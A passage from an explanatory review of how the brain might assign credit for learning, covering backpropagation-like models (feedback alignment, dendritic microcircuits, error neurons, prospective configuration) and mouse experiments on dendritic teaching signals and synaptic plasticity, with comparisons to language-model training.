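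The hidden unit from the earlier explanation of backpropagation can illustrate their argument. It feeds three units through weights of 1, 2 and −3, and their errors are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, which gives it an error of −1.1. Suppose a teaching signal instead changes the activities of the three units by −0.02, 0.05 and −0.01, a tenth of each error in the direction that reduces the loss. If the feedback weights match the forward ones, the hidden unit's input changes by

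(1 × −0.02) + (2 × 0.05) + (−3 × −0.01) = 0.11

If the slope of the neuron's response is 1, its activity also rises by 0.11, which is a tenth of its error with the sign reversed. This change then travels back through the earlier layers, one at a time. Each synapse changes in proportion to the incoming activity times the change in the receiving neuron's activity, and this synaptic change is a small gradient step.

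The sign of the error is now given by whether activity rises or falls, so no neuron has to fire at a negative rate. The slope φ′ also needs no separate calculation, because the neuron's response to the extra input already includes it. Lillicrap and colleagues add that a synapse could measure the change by comparing the receiving neuron's firing rate just before and just after an incoming spike. This resembles spike-timing-dependent plasticity, an experimentally observed rule in which the order of two neurons' spikes determines whether the synapse between them strengthens.

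However, the argument requires feedback weights that match the forward weights. It also assumes that feedback exactly reproduces the earlier layer's activity without a teaching signal. If it does not, the change in activity includes reconstruction errors as well as credit.

A related method, target propagation, learns the feedback weights instead of copying them. It trains each set of feedback weights to recover a layer's activity from the activity of the next layer. A version called difference target propagation then corrects for imperfect recovery:

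target for this layer = h + g(target for next layer) − g(activity of next layer)

where h is the layer's present activity and g is the learned feedback. If the next layer is already at its target, the last two terms cancel and the layer has nothing to learn, however inaccurate g may be.

The remaining drawback of many activity-difference methods is the time they take, because the network has to settle twice, once with the teaching signal and once without it. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) that any settling process is probably too slow for a brain that has to act in real time.

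### Feedback in a separate dendrite

The shape of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, could keep feedback separate from sensory input. Signals from earlier areas arrive mostly on the basal dendrites, close to the cell body. Much of the feedback from higher areas arrives on the apical dendrite, a long upper branch electrically distant from the cell body.

Guerguiev and colleagues built their digit network from simplified neurons of this kind. The network first receives an image without any teaching signal. In a second phase, a current pushes the output neurons towards the correct answer while the image stays on. At the end of each phase, the model averages the apical voltage over the last 20 to 30 milliseconds and converts it into a "plateau potential", modelled on the prolonged voltage rises that occur in real apical dendrites. The difference between the two plateau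 potentials is the neuron's teaching signal. The feedback weights are random. Each neuron computes its own signal, so the brain would not need extra cells to carry errors, but the model still has to alternate between two phases.

Sacramento, Bengio and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic cortical microcircuits approximate the backpropagation algorithm*, removed the phases by adding inhibitory interneurons, cells that act within their own area. The apical voltage is then

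apical voltage = feedback from the next area − inhibition from interneurons

The inhibitory synapses adjust until inhibition cancels the feedback and the apical dendrite is silent. Suppose the feedback to one neuron is normally 0.6, and inhibition has adjusted to match it. A teaching signal then changes the activity of the next area, and the feedback rises to 0.7. The interneurons respond mainly to activity in their own area, so the inhibition stays near 0.6 and about 0.1 remains. This remainder raises the voltage of the cell body above what the basal input alone would produce. The basal synapses then strengthen until they account for the difference, so learning can run continuously.

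Sacramento and colleagues proved that these updates match backpropagation if the feedback is very weak and its weights equal the forward ones. Most of their simulations instead used fixed random feedback and relied on alignment. In one simulation, the forward weights came to within about 45 degrees of the feedback weights.

The model depends on accurate cancellation, because a synapse responds to a cancellation mistake as it would to a real error. To keep the inhibition accurate, each interneuron receives a guiding signal from one particular neuron in the next area, which is a demanding requirement for real wiring. Galloni and colleagues found that a dendritic model that also obeyed Dale's law was similarly sensitive to inaccurate cancellation. When the connections onto the interneurons stayed at their random starting values, the cancellation failed and the network classified digits poorly.

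### Separate neurons for errors

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, return to the idea of cells that carry errors. Their model has several cortical areas, which correspond to the layers of an artificial network. Each area contains representation neurons, which carry the computation, and error neurons. The researchers tentatively identify the representation neurons with pyramidal cells deep in the cortex and the error neurons with pyramidal cells nearer the surface.

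Error neurons receive signals from the error neurons of a neighbouring area and multiply them by the slope of the local representation neurons' response:

e = φ′(u) × Σ B e_next

In this way, the cells carry out the backward equation of backpropagation. The error neurons then send their output to nearby representation neurons, which add it to their ordinary input. A synapse onto a representation neuron changes in proportion to the incoming activity times the part of the neuron's voltage that the ordinary input does not explain.

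Each neuron's output depends on how fast its voltage is changing as well as on the voltage itself. This compensates for the delay while a cell charges, so errors and activity can flow at the same time. Connections between areas follow densities measured in the macaque visual cortex, including routes that skip an area.

The model learned several small tasks. With five neurons of each kind, it balanced a pole on a moving cart as reliably as the standard controller it was trained to imitate. With three of each, it stored a signal long enough to compare it with a second one. It also nearly matched backpropagation on a small classification problem and learned to draw digits from their labels.

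A more demanding test measured how learning changes with depth. The researchers built "teacher" networks with random weights and trained networks of the same shape to imitate them, so deeper networks faced harder tasks. The error-neuron model matched backpropagation at every depth. Two dendritic models, including the one by Sacramento and colleagues, fell behind when errors had to cross more than two areas. The deepest comparison, with five areas, is less informative because backpropagation did about as well when only the last three areas learned as when all five did.

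Max and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model gets its error signals. A dendritic model has to reconstruct the error in every area by subtracting inhibition from feedback, so an imperfect subtraction in one area sends a faulty signal to the next. Error neurons pass the signal along without reconstructing it. The researchers traced the second dendritic model's poor performance directly to imperfect inhibition.

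They also question whether useful errors reached the first hidden layer in the digit experiments by Sacramento and colleagues, since a network without that layer can perform equally well. Sacramento's group had tried to show that they did by freezing the weights between the two hidden layers. The test error rose only from 1.96% to 2.11%, which the group took as evidence that the earlier weights had learned something useful. The teacher networks are a better test because training the output weights alone is not enough to imitate them well.

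Error neurons raise the problem of signs again, because those in the model can produce negative output and real neurons cannot. The researchers leave the solution to later work. Learning also failed when the error neurons' baselines varied even slightly, because a shifted baseline can reverse the sign of an error. The representation neurons tolerated much more variation. The failure with error neurons supports the earlier warning by Guerguiev and colleagues about noisy signed errors.

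The simulations also do not fully solve weight transport. In principle, the feedback weights could learn to match the forward weights by using random fluctuations in neural activity. To save computation, the researchers instead set the feedback weights to a noisy copy of the forward weights.

Some of these networks learned well even though their weight changes pointed up to 90 degrees away from those backpropagation would have made. Similarity to backpropagation may therefore be the wrong standard for judging a learning rule.

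### Letting activity settle before the weights change

Predictive coding is an older theory in which neurons try to predict one another's activity and learn from the mistakes. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next. Leaving out the bending function, the total error, or "energy", is

E = ½ Σₗ ‖xₗ − Wₗ xₗ₋₁‖²

where xₗ is the activity of layer l. During learning, the input and the correct output stay fixed. The activities in between shift to reduce E, and then the weights change to reduce it further. Both steps use only the activity of neighbouring neurons and the weights between them.

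If the activities hardly move before the weights change, the updates closely match those of backpropagation. Earlier researchers achieved this by making the teaching signal extremely weak or brief. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that this suppresses the most useful feature of these networks. They propose a principle called prospective configuration, in which activity first settles into the pattern the network should produce after learning, and the weights then change to make this pattern permanent.

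Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

Suppose one hidden neuron links the sight to the predictions of the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1. The sight has a value of 1, so both predictions are 1, but the correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight into the hidden neuron and the weight from it to the sound. Lowering the weight into the hidden neuron also weakens the prediction of the smell, which was correct.

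In prospective configuration, the hidden activity settles before the weights change. The energy is lowest when this activity is 2/3, a compromise between the sight, the missing sound and the smell. At this level the smell prediction is too low by 1/3, so the smell weight increases while the other two decrease. The table compares one update of each kind, with step sizes that reduce the sound prediction by nearly the same amount.

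| Method | Step size | Sound (target 0) | Smell (target 1) | Target alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Prospective configuration | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Target alignment is the cosine of the angle between the change in the output and the direction of the target. A value of 1 means the output moves straight towards the target. In simulations by Song and colleagues, target alignment fell with depth under backpropagation because of the interference between layers described earlier, but it stayed much higher under prospective configuration.

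The effect on learning was clearest in conditions like those an animal faces. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the weights changed after every example, with learning rates tuned separately for each method. It also did better with little data, when the meaning of the outputs kept changing, and on three reinforcement learning tasks. A network that alternated between two sets of clothing images forgot less of each set with prospective configuration, and the error in a 15-layer image classifier fell faster.

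Larger batches reduced the advantage, because averaging over examples smooths out backpropagation's erratic updates. Engineers nearly always train in batches, so these results matter more for comparисons with the brain than for training large models.

Song and colleagues also reproduced a human experiment on movement. Participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when the background was red. Later, some had a trial that combined the red background with the force that had gone with blue. This changed how they moved on the next blue trial, although they had not seen blue in between.

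In a small network trained with prospective configuration, feedback about the force partly activated the hidden neuron for the blue context, so the weights leading out of it could change. With backpropagation, that neuron's activity was zero, so those weights did not change. More abstract statistical models had already explained this experiment, so it is stronger evidence against plain backpropagation than for prospective configuration.

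The settling in prospective configuration takes many steps on an ordinary computer, and it may take too long in the brain if the activity has to stabilize before the stimulus changes. Song and colleagues reply that the weights can change while the activity is still settling, in which case the updates start out like those of backpropagation and gradually become prospective. Their networks also need matching forward and feedback weights. Both sets receive the same changes, so they stay equal if they start equal, and a gradual decay of all weights could remove any initial difference.

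### How far the rules scale

Many of the proposed rules perform well on handwritten digits, as these test errors show. The test error for Guerguiev's network comes from Sacramento and colleagues.

| Rule | Test error | Backpropagation, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment (Lillicrap and colleagues) | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Dendrites with two phases (Guerguiev and colleagues) | 3.2% | |
| Dendrites with interneurons (Sacramento and colleagues) | 1.96% | 1.53% |

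These differences are small, but recognising digits is too easy a task to show much about how the rules scale. In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested versions of feedback alignment and target propagation on two harder datasets, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). The rules did significantly worse than backpropagation on both, and none could train a large network effectively on ImageNet. The gap was especially wide in networks whose units each receive input from only a small part of the image, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

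Newer methods have narrowed the gap. Kang and colleagues learn the feedback weights by adding random noise to a layer's activity, which normally takes more trials as the layer grows. But the activity of a trained layer varies mainly along a few directions, and most of the useful gradient lies along them too. Restricting the noise to d such directions gives an expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients of about

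α k / (k + d + 1)

after k perturbations, where α is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in those directions. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units varies along 50 directions, and α is 0.8. Ten perturbations then give an angle of about 69 degrees, compared with 84 degrees for unrestricted noise. The restriction also sets a limit, because with α at 0.8 the angle cannot fall below about 27 degrees however many trials there are.

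With this method, a network came close to backpropagation's performance on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an older image classifier, did clearly better with restricted noise than with unrestricted noise, but backpropagation still did better than both. The method avoids copying weights, but the output layer still learned from exact gradients. The brain would also need some way to confine its noise to the right directions.

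Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing Blame*, measured how much accuracy a network loses by obeying Dale's law. They split every layer into excitatory and inhibitory streams and gave each hidden unit the error of one output, assigned in a fixed rotation. The network reached 96.7% accuracy on digits but only 61.7% on CIFAR-10. Direct feedback alignment, without Dale's law, reached 97.6% and 69.1%.

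In reinforcement learning, the ranking depended on the task. The same approach scored about 5,500 on a simulated running task, and backpropagation scored 3,500. On Craftax, a complex exploration game, it scored 20.9 and backpropagation 27.0. Yamada and colleagues also cite 2020 work in which direct feedback alignment trained transformers, so the 2018 results do not rule out random feedback in every modern architecture.

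Another 2026 proposal, *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* by Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, divides credit assignment among different types of cell. It suggests that separate feedback pathways control the balance of excitation and inhibition in dendrites. This balance determines when a neuron fires in rapid bursts, which drive changes in its synapses. The model learns complex image recognition and reward-driven tasks without pausing to process errors. It also predicts that interneurons limit how many independent error signals an area can receive, which could explain why interneuron density varies across the cortex.

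A learning rule's poor scaling is only indirect evidence that the brain does not use it. These simulations leave out the brain's evolved wiring and several kinds of plasticity, which may explain a weak result. But Bartunov and colleagues argue that people learn many complex tasks for which evolution cannot have prepared them, so the brain probably has a powerful general learning rule. On this view, a rule that fits the anatomy but cannot learn difficult tasks is still missing something important.

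## What recordings from learning animals show

A vectorized teaching signal, unlike a broadcast reward, could make some neurons more active and others less active. To tell the two signals apart in a living brain, researchers have to know which neurons should become more active, and in ordinary behaviour they don't know this. The neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gave piano practice as an example in a March 2026 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Recordings from a student's brain would show changes that accompany learning, but not which neurons to adjust to make the student play better.

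### A task with a known gradient

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing each neuron's role in the task. A brain-computer interface turns brain activity directly into an outcome, such as a movement on a screen. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, but the figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

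The researchers trained six mice for two weeks. They recorded from pyramidal neurons in layer 5, deep in the cortex, in an area towards the back of the brain called the retrosplenial cortex. A fluorescent protein made each neuron brighter when calcium entered it, as happens when a neuron fires. In each mouse, the researchers picked eight or ten neurons with clear signals, and a random number generator divided them into two equal groups, P+ and P−. A computer then calculated

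control signal = mean activity of P+ − mean activity of P−

and used the result to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. When the control signal reached a target value, the pattern became horizontal and the mouse got a drop of sugar water. If this did not happen within 28 seconds, the screen went black and a new trial began. The researchers set the target so that the activity they had recorded before training would have reached it in half of the trials.

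In this task, the direct effect of every neuron on success is known. With five neurons in each group, an increase of 0.1 in the activity of one P+ neuron raises the control signal by 0.02, and the same increase in a P− neuron lowers it by 0.02. This calculation leaves out any influence the neurons may have on one another. The two groups were mixed in the same patch of cortex and the division was random, so the brain could not have been wired in advance to treat them differently.

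The mice succeeded in 63% of trials on average over the first eight days and 80% over the last six. They improved mainly because the P− neurons became less active, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

### Comparing a dendrite with its own cell body

The models that keep feedback in the apical dendrite predict that the dendrite carries information the cell body lacks. This is hard to measure because the two are usually active together. Francioni and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's trunk at two depths, once near the cell body, or soma, and once just below the point where the trunk divides into its uppermost branches. For each neuron, they fitted a straight line that predicted the size of a dendritic event from the size of the somatic event that came with it. Their measure was the difference between the real dendritic event and this prediction:

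residual = dendritic event − (a × somatic event + b)

where a and b are the slope and intercept of the line. If the line predicts a dendritic event of 2.0 and the recording shows 2.5, the residual is 0.5 and the dendrite has amplified the event. A negative residual means that the event was weaker in the dendrite than expected. Because of the way the line is fitted, the residual has no linear correlation with the size of the somatic event.

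Two checks suggested that the residual depends on input to the upper (apical) dendrite. It fell under anaesthesia, which reduces feedback from higher areas. It also fell when the researchers used light to activate a type of inhibitory interneuron that acts on this dendrite and sits in layer 1, the top layer of the cortex.

They then trained linear classifiers, which choose between two categories using a weighted sum of their inputs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly shuffled labels.

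| What the classifier had to distinguish | Accuracy | Shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| amplified and weakened events, from other neurons' activity in the previous two seconds | 61% | 50% |
| successful and failed trials, from residuals in the two seconds after the outcome | 63% | 52% |
| successful and failed trials, from residuals in the two seconds before the outcome | 57% | 49% |

All three results were above chance, but not far above it. The 61% is also an average over only the 82 of 466 neurons in which the classifier's confidence was significantly related to the size of the residual. The 466 must include the same cells on different days, because six mice with at most ten selected neurons each give at most 60.

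The 57% matters most for learning because it shows that the residuals contained some information about success before the reward arrived. The mouse could already see how close the pattern was to horizontal, so its dendrites may have been receiving visual information about its progress.

### Opposite signals in the two groups

The main test compared the P+ and P− neurons while the error, the distance from the target, was changing. The residuals in the two groups moved in opposite directions, whereas they would be expected to rise and fall together if every dendrite received the same signal. The table gives the average residuals in standard deviations.

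| Group | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The gap between the groups was only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the signal was small compared with the variation between neurons. But all six mice showed the same pattern, which would happen by chance in about one in 32 experiments. This is good evidence that these dendrites receive more information about success than a single scalar signal. A broadcast reward could still work alongside a more specific signal.

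The result is less conclusive about how specific the signal is. Within each group, P+ or P−, all of a mouse's neurons had the same effect on the pattern. The experiment could therefore show that the two groups received different signals, but not that each neuron received a value matched to its own contribution, as backpropagation would require.

The opposite signs might also have a simpler cause. P+ neurons tend to be active when the error is falling, so any input that rises with the activity of a neuron's own group would produce a similar pattern. Francioni and colleagues tested part of this explanation by looking only at neurons whose somatic activity was the same whether the error was rising or falling, and the pattern remained. However, they also found the pattern in neurons that did not control the screen but whose activity was correlated with one of the two groups. Those neurons may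 have helped indirectly, through their connections to the P+ or P− cells. If they did not, the signal depends partly on which neurons are active together, not only on which ones affect the result.

The dendritic signals followed the change in the error rather than the error itself. Suppose the error is 0.6 at two moments, having just fallen from 0.8 at one and risen from 0.4 at the other. Ordinary backpropagation would give a neuron the same signal both times. In the mice, the average signal depended on whether the error had fallen or risen. Francioni and colleagues note that their results could also fit difference target propagation, because the dendrites seemed to carry a target for the cell body as well as information about the error.

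The signals appeared while the mouse was performing the task and needed no separate teaching phase. This timing fits the dendritic model of Sacramento and colleagues better than that of Guerguiev and colleagues. The match is only partial, though, because the apical dendrite in the Sacramento model signals a remaining error even when that error is constant.

The recordings also don't rule out separate error neurons. The source of the signals is unknown, and Francioni and colleagues suggest they might come from higher cortical areas, chemicals such as dopamine, or local circuits. Error neurons elsewhere in the cortex, like those Max and colleagues propose, could in principle produce a similar pattern in the neurons that receive their output.

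The preprint describes the finding as the first biological evidence of a vectorized instructive signal in the brain. The MIT article makes the safer claim that it is the first such evidence in the cortex. Climbing fibres in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain involved in movement, already have a recognized teaching role, according to *Cerebellar climbing fibers impact experience-dependent plasticity in the mouse primary somatosensory cortex*.

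### Does learning need the dendritic signal?

Francioni and colleagues tested whether the signals matter for learning by training a second set of mice while activating the layer 1 interneurons throughout the task. The difference between P+ and P− dendrites disappeared. These mice succeeded in 51% of trials in the first eight days and 56% in the last six, neither clearly better than chance.

The researchers had set the target using activity recorded with the interneurons switched on, so the mice should have been able to reach it. But the intervention affected much more than the teaching signal. In a separate set of recordings, it reduced the rate of events near the cell body to about a fifth of normal. The mice may have failed to learn because their neurons were too quiet, or because the intervention disrupted some other function of the dendrites. They also came from a different genetic line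 than the original six mice, which served as the comparison group.

With the interneurons active, the classifier distinguished successful from failed trials 54% of the time using residuals from before the outcome. This was neither significantly above the shuffled control nor clearly below the original 57%.

A study of another brain area makes a general failure of the neurons a less likely explanation. In *Tuft dendrites in frontal motor cortex enable flexible learning*, Maristany de Las Casas, Killmann and colleagues (2026) activated interneurons that inhibit dendrites in the anterolateral motor cortex, a frontal area that helps mice choose actions. The tuft is the spray of fine branches at the top of the apical dendrite. The mice had trouble relearning when the rule changed, but behaviour they had already learned was unaffected. If the inhibition had stopped the area from working, the old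 behaviour should have suffered too, unless it no longer depended on that area.

Neither experiment shows that the dendritic signals change synapses. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals might instead help control the neurons' activity from moment to moment. Such control could improve performance during a trial without causing any lasting change.

### Activity after a missed lick

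Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, looked for related signals in a more natural task. Their mice learned to lick a spout on the left or right, depending on the pitch of a tone. The researchers then moved both spouts one millimetre to the right, so the left spout blocked some licks that had previously reached the right one. The share of right-cued trials in which a mouse aimed right but hit the left spout rose from 6% to 42%.

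After about half of these misses, the mouse made a second lick towards the correct spout. After the rest, it gave up or licked the wrong spout again. The initial mistake and the penalty, a 15-second wait, were the same in both cases. A small group of tuft dendrites in the anterolateral motor cortex became strongly active when the mouse tried to correct itself, but much less so when it did not. Cell bodies responded most strongly on correct trials and almost equally to the two kinds of miss.

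A dendrite that received only the error should respond to both kinds of miss, unless the mouse sometimes failed to notice its mistake. The result is evidence against the simplest dendritic models, in which apical activity reflects the error alone. It fits better with a signal that combines the error with the intended target or the action that follows.

On average, the activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick touched the spout, which is too late to have started the correction. This timing makes it more plausible that the activity plays a role in learning, but Scheib and colleagues did not test whether blocking it would prevent learning.

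The reviews in eLife's *Peer review process* call the study important and the evidence compelling, though one reviewer describes the work as "largely observational". Another points out that the mice never fully mastered the new positions, since their error rate was still about 38% late in training. The researchers recorded dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days, so they could compare the two populations but not a dendrite with its own cell body. They therefore had no equivalent of the residual that Francioni and colleagues used.

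*Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* (2026) provides some evidence about where tuft signals come from. It reports measurements of glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, arriving at dendrites in the same area during a similar licking task. Large electrical events in a tuft came with extended periods of input specific to that dendrite. A vectorized teaching signal would need such input, but the finding does not establish that the input carries information about errors.

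### Two rules in one neuron

The experiments described so far measured activity, but the proposed learning rules concern synapses. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, followed individual synapses on layer 2/3 pyramidal cells in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. These cells are nearer the surface than those in the brain-computer interface study.

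The mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone, and became faster and more consistent over two weeks. Dolan (2025) explains in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds* that the researchers used one sensor to detect glutamate arriving at each synapse and another to detect calcium in the receiving neuron. They could therefore see when a synapse was active, when its neighbours were active and when the neuron fired.

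Different events predicted which synapses would strengthen on the two kinds of dendrite. In simplified form, the rules are

basal: change ∝ activity of the synapse × firing of the neuron

apical: change ∝ activity of the synapse × activity of nearby synapses

The sign ∝ means "increases with". The first rule is Hebbian. The second does not involve the neuron's output, so two nearby apical synapses that are often active together can strengthen even if the neuron stays silent.

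Wright and colleagues tested this difference by preventing some neurons from firing. Basal synapses then strengthened less, but apical synapses were unaffected. This is stronger evidence than the correlations alone, because it shows that basal strengthening depends partly on the neuron's firing, while apical strengthening does not require it. Dolan adds that most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training and tended to occur in neurons that later became more involved in the movement.

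The basal result fits models in which basal synapses learn from the neuron's output, including the one by Sacramento and colleagues. The apical result is harder to fit into the proposals covered earlier, because none of them gives neighbouring synapses a special role. Under a rule that changes feedback and forward synapses in step and needs the receiving neuron to fire, blocking that neuron's output should also have affected its apical synapses.

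In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* (2025), senior researcher Takaki Komiyama says the discovery "fundamentally changes" the understanding of how the brain solves credit assignment. The study shows that a theory with one rule for every synapse is too simple for these neurons. But neither rule includes an error or a reward, so for the synaptic changes to improve the movement, some other signal would have to influence which inputs are active or when the neuron fires. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Synapses in individual neurons do not follow a single strategy during learning*, neuroscientist Daniel Tornero calls the study descriptive and says its main limitation is that it used mice.

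Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) found earlier evidence that the two kinds of dendrite can change separately. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, they trained mice to fear a sound and recorded from layer 2/3 neurons in the auditory cortex. Responses to the sound grew in the tuft but not in the basal dendrites, and the neurons fired more when the sound played. In the lever task, by contrast, synapses strengthened on both kinds of dendrite, so how much each kind changes may depend on the task or the brain area.

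### Learning from a single event

Another learning rule operates in the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex that is important for memory and navigation. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. They can acquire this response through behavioural-timescale plasticity, which depends on a plateau potential in the dendrite. *Local processors* (2026), a review of research on dendrites, explains that such potentials are larger than the sum of the inputs that produce them.

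According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023), a single plateau in the upper dendrites can strengthen synapses that were active in the seconds before or after it. Hebbian strengthening normally has a much shorter time window and often needs repetition.

Suppose a mouse runs along a track at 20 centimetres per second and a plateau occurs at the one-metre mark. An input that was active two seconds earlier, at 60 centimetres, could strengthen even though the neuron did not fire there. The time window is asymmetrical around the plateau, which may allow the neuron to respond before the animal reaches a place.

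This kind of plasticity supports one idea in Guerguiev and colleagues' model, that a plateau in the apical dendrite can control learning at other synapses on the same neuron. But their model compares two plateaus to calculate an error, while in the hippocampus a single plateau is enough to trigger learning. The review describes the plateau as an instructive signal. It can occur when inhibition of the dendrite falls, inputs are strong and chemical conditions are favourable, for example while an animal explores a new environment or reaches a place that matters for its task.

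The long time window could also help with temporal credit assignment, since it can link a synapse to an event seconds later. The window does not determine which neurons should have the plateau. If plateaus occur in the neurons whose changes would most improve behaviour, some other process has to select those neurons. If plateaus occur more or less at random, the rule stores what happened without assigning credit for success.

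## Where cortical learning and gradient training differ

Even if the cortex computed exact gradients, a child and a language model would learn under very different conditions. They differ in how much data they get, how many connections they can adjust, whether they keep learning during use, and how much structure exists before learning starts. Yet trained networks can predict brain recordings well, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that networks and brains work in similar ways.

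### A lifetime of words

Children hear 100,000 to a million words a month, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). By age three they have heard at most about 30 to 40 million. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts training sets into years of human experience, assuming 30,000 words a day and treating a token as roughly a word. The last row of the table applies the same conversion to the 33 trillion tokens reported in *DeepSeek-V4*.

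| Model | Training tokens | Equivalent human experience |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.5 billion | 320 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| LLaMA-3.2-3b | 9 trillion | about 820,000 years |
| DeepSeek's larger model | 33 trillion | about 3 million years |

Children also seem to use their data differently. Frank analyzed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In simplified form, the model that fitted best was

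odds of saying a word = C × age^κ

where C depends on the child and the word. If κ is 1, each month of experience counts equally, and if κ is larger, later months count for more. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose the odds that a child says a certain word at 15 months are 1 to 1,000. With κ at 1, the odds double by 30 months, and the probability is still only 0.2%. With κ at 10.6, they rise about 1,550-fold, and the probability is 61%.

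Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard, and found a κ of around 1. The comparison does not isolate the learning rule, because a child's memory and processing speed also mature with age, and knowing some words helps a child work out new ones. It also rests on a statistical fit to parents' reports rather than an experiment.

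Better design can close part of the gap in data efficiency without a new learning rule. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on a fixed, child-sized amount of text. Large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child, but the winning entries, which also used backpropagation, outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

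The gap is harder to close for meaning than for grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age improved acceptably on grammar with more data, but less on meaning and knowledge of the world. One reason may be that transcripts leave out what the child was seeing and doing.

### Many synapses, few examples

The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, about 35 times the number of weights in Kimi K3, the largest of the open models described earlier. They link some 80 billion neurons, according to a 2023 *New Yorker* profile of Hinton, republished with annotations by Scanlan. Counting connections probably understates the difference, because dendrites do some processing of their own. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that this gives a single cortical neuron much more computing capacity than an artificial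 unit's weighted sum.

The ratio of connections to training examples differs even more. In an interview published as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton treated each fixation of the eyes as one example and estimated about 10 billion fixations in a lifetime. That gives the brain 10,000 synapses per example. DeepSeek's larger model has about 20 training tokens for every weight. The two ratios are only loosely comparable because a fixation contains far more information than a token. Still, they suggest that the brain has far more connections relative to its data than a language model does.

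Hinton tested whether backpropagation could work in a network that, like the brain, has far more connections than training examples. He trained a network with about half a billion weights on the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and it still learned to recognise them. He suggested that such a network quickly reaches zero errors on its training examples and then stops changing, before it can fit accidental patterns. An excess of connections is therefore not in itself evidence against backpropagation in the brain.

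### Learning during use

In the lever experiment, the mice's synapses changed while the animals performed the task, whereas a released language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it and change mainly between releases. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean critique of Hinton's recent claims, explains that a chatbot can seem to learn from a user because the software stores earlier messages and adds them to the input.

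One reason to keep the weights fixed is that new learning can destroy old learning. In the earlier model that adds two weighted inputs, inputs of 1 and 1 give the correct output of 2 when both weights are 1. Suppose the model is then trained on a new example with inputs of 1 and 0 and a target of 0. The second weight has a gradient of zero, so only the first weight changes, and it falls to 0. The output for the new example is now correct, but the output for the old one has dropped to 1.

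Weights of 0 and 2 would fit both examples, and training on both together would find them. The second stage of training missed this solution because the old example no longer contributed to the gradient. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can avoid it by mixing old data into every batch, but an animal cannot repeat its past experiences. Etter discusses a possible solution called replay, in which the brain reactivates patterns from earlier experience while offline. The learning rule may matter too, since prospective configuration reduced forgetting in Song and colleagues' simulations.

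### What evolution supplies

A network starts with random weights in an architecture that engineers chose, while a newborn's brain already has specialized areas, many types of cell and organized connections. But the genome cannot specify the strength of every synapse. Its roughly three billion letters hold at most about six billion bits, or one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome can specify rules for wiring the brain, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that such rules account for much of what animals can do soon after birth.

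This makes it unclear where a fair comparison should begin. On an October 2023 panel (CBMM, 2023), Hinton said that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. He argued that the undergraduate and a trained language model differ much less in how many examples they need for a new task. On this view, pretraining gives a model the background that people get from evolution and upbringing. But Frank notes that models can typically learn from a few examples in a prompt only after training on vastly more data than a child receives.

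### Hinton's change of view

Hinton spent decades trying to work out how the brain could implement backpropagation. In the 2022 interview he still thought it possible, but said the brain was probably not using it. He was more certain that the brain does not use backpropagation through time, the version for networks that carry activity from one moment to the next. This method stores a sequence of activity and then works backward through it, which he considered incompatible with a visual system that has to process new input continuously. His interviewer, Stephen José Hanson, replied that a slower system running in parallel might do this, and that such arguments come close to "proof by lack of imagination". Hinton accepted the general point.

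He went further on the CBMM panel in 2023, saying he had believed for 50 years that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but no longer really did. He now suspected that digital networks were a better form of intelligence, one that uses too much energy to evolve.

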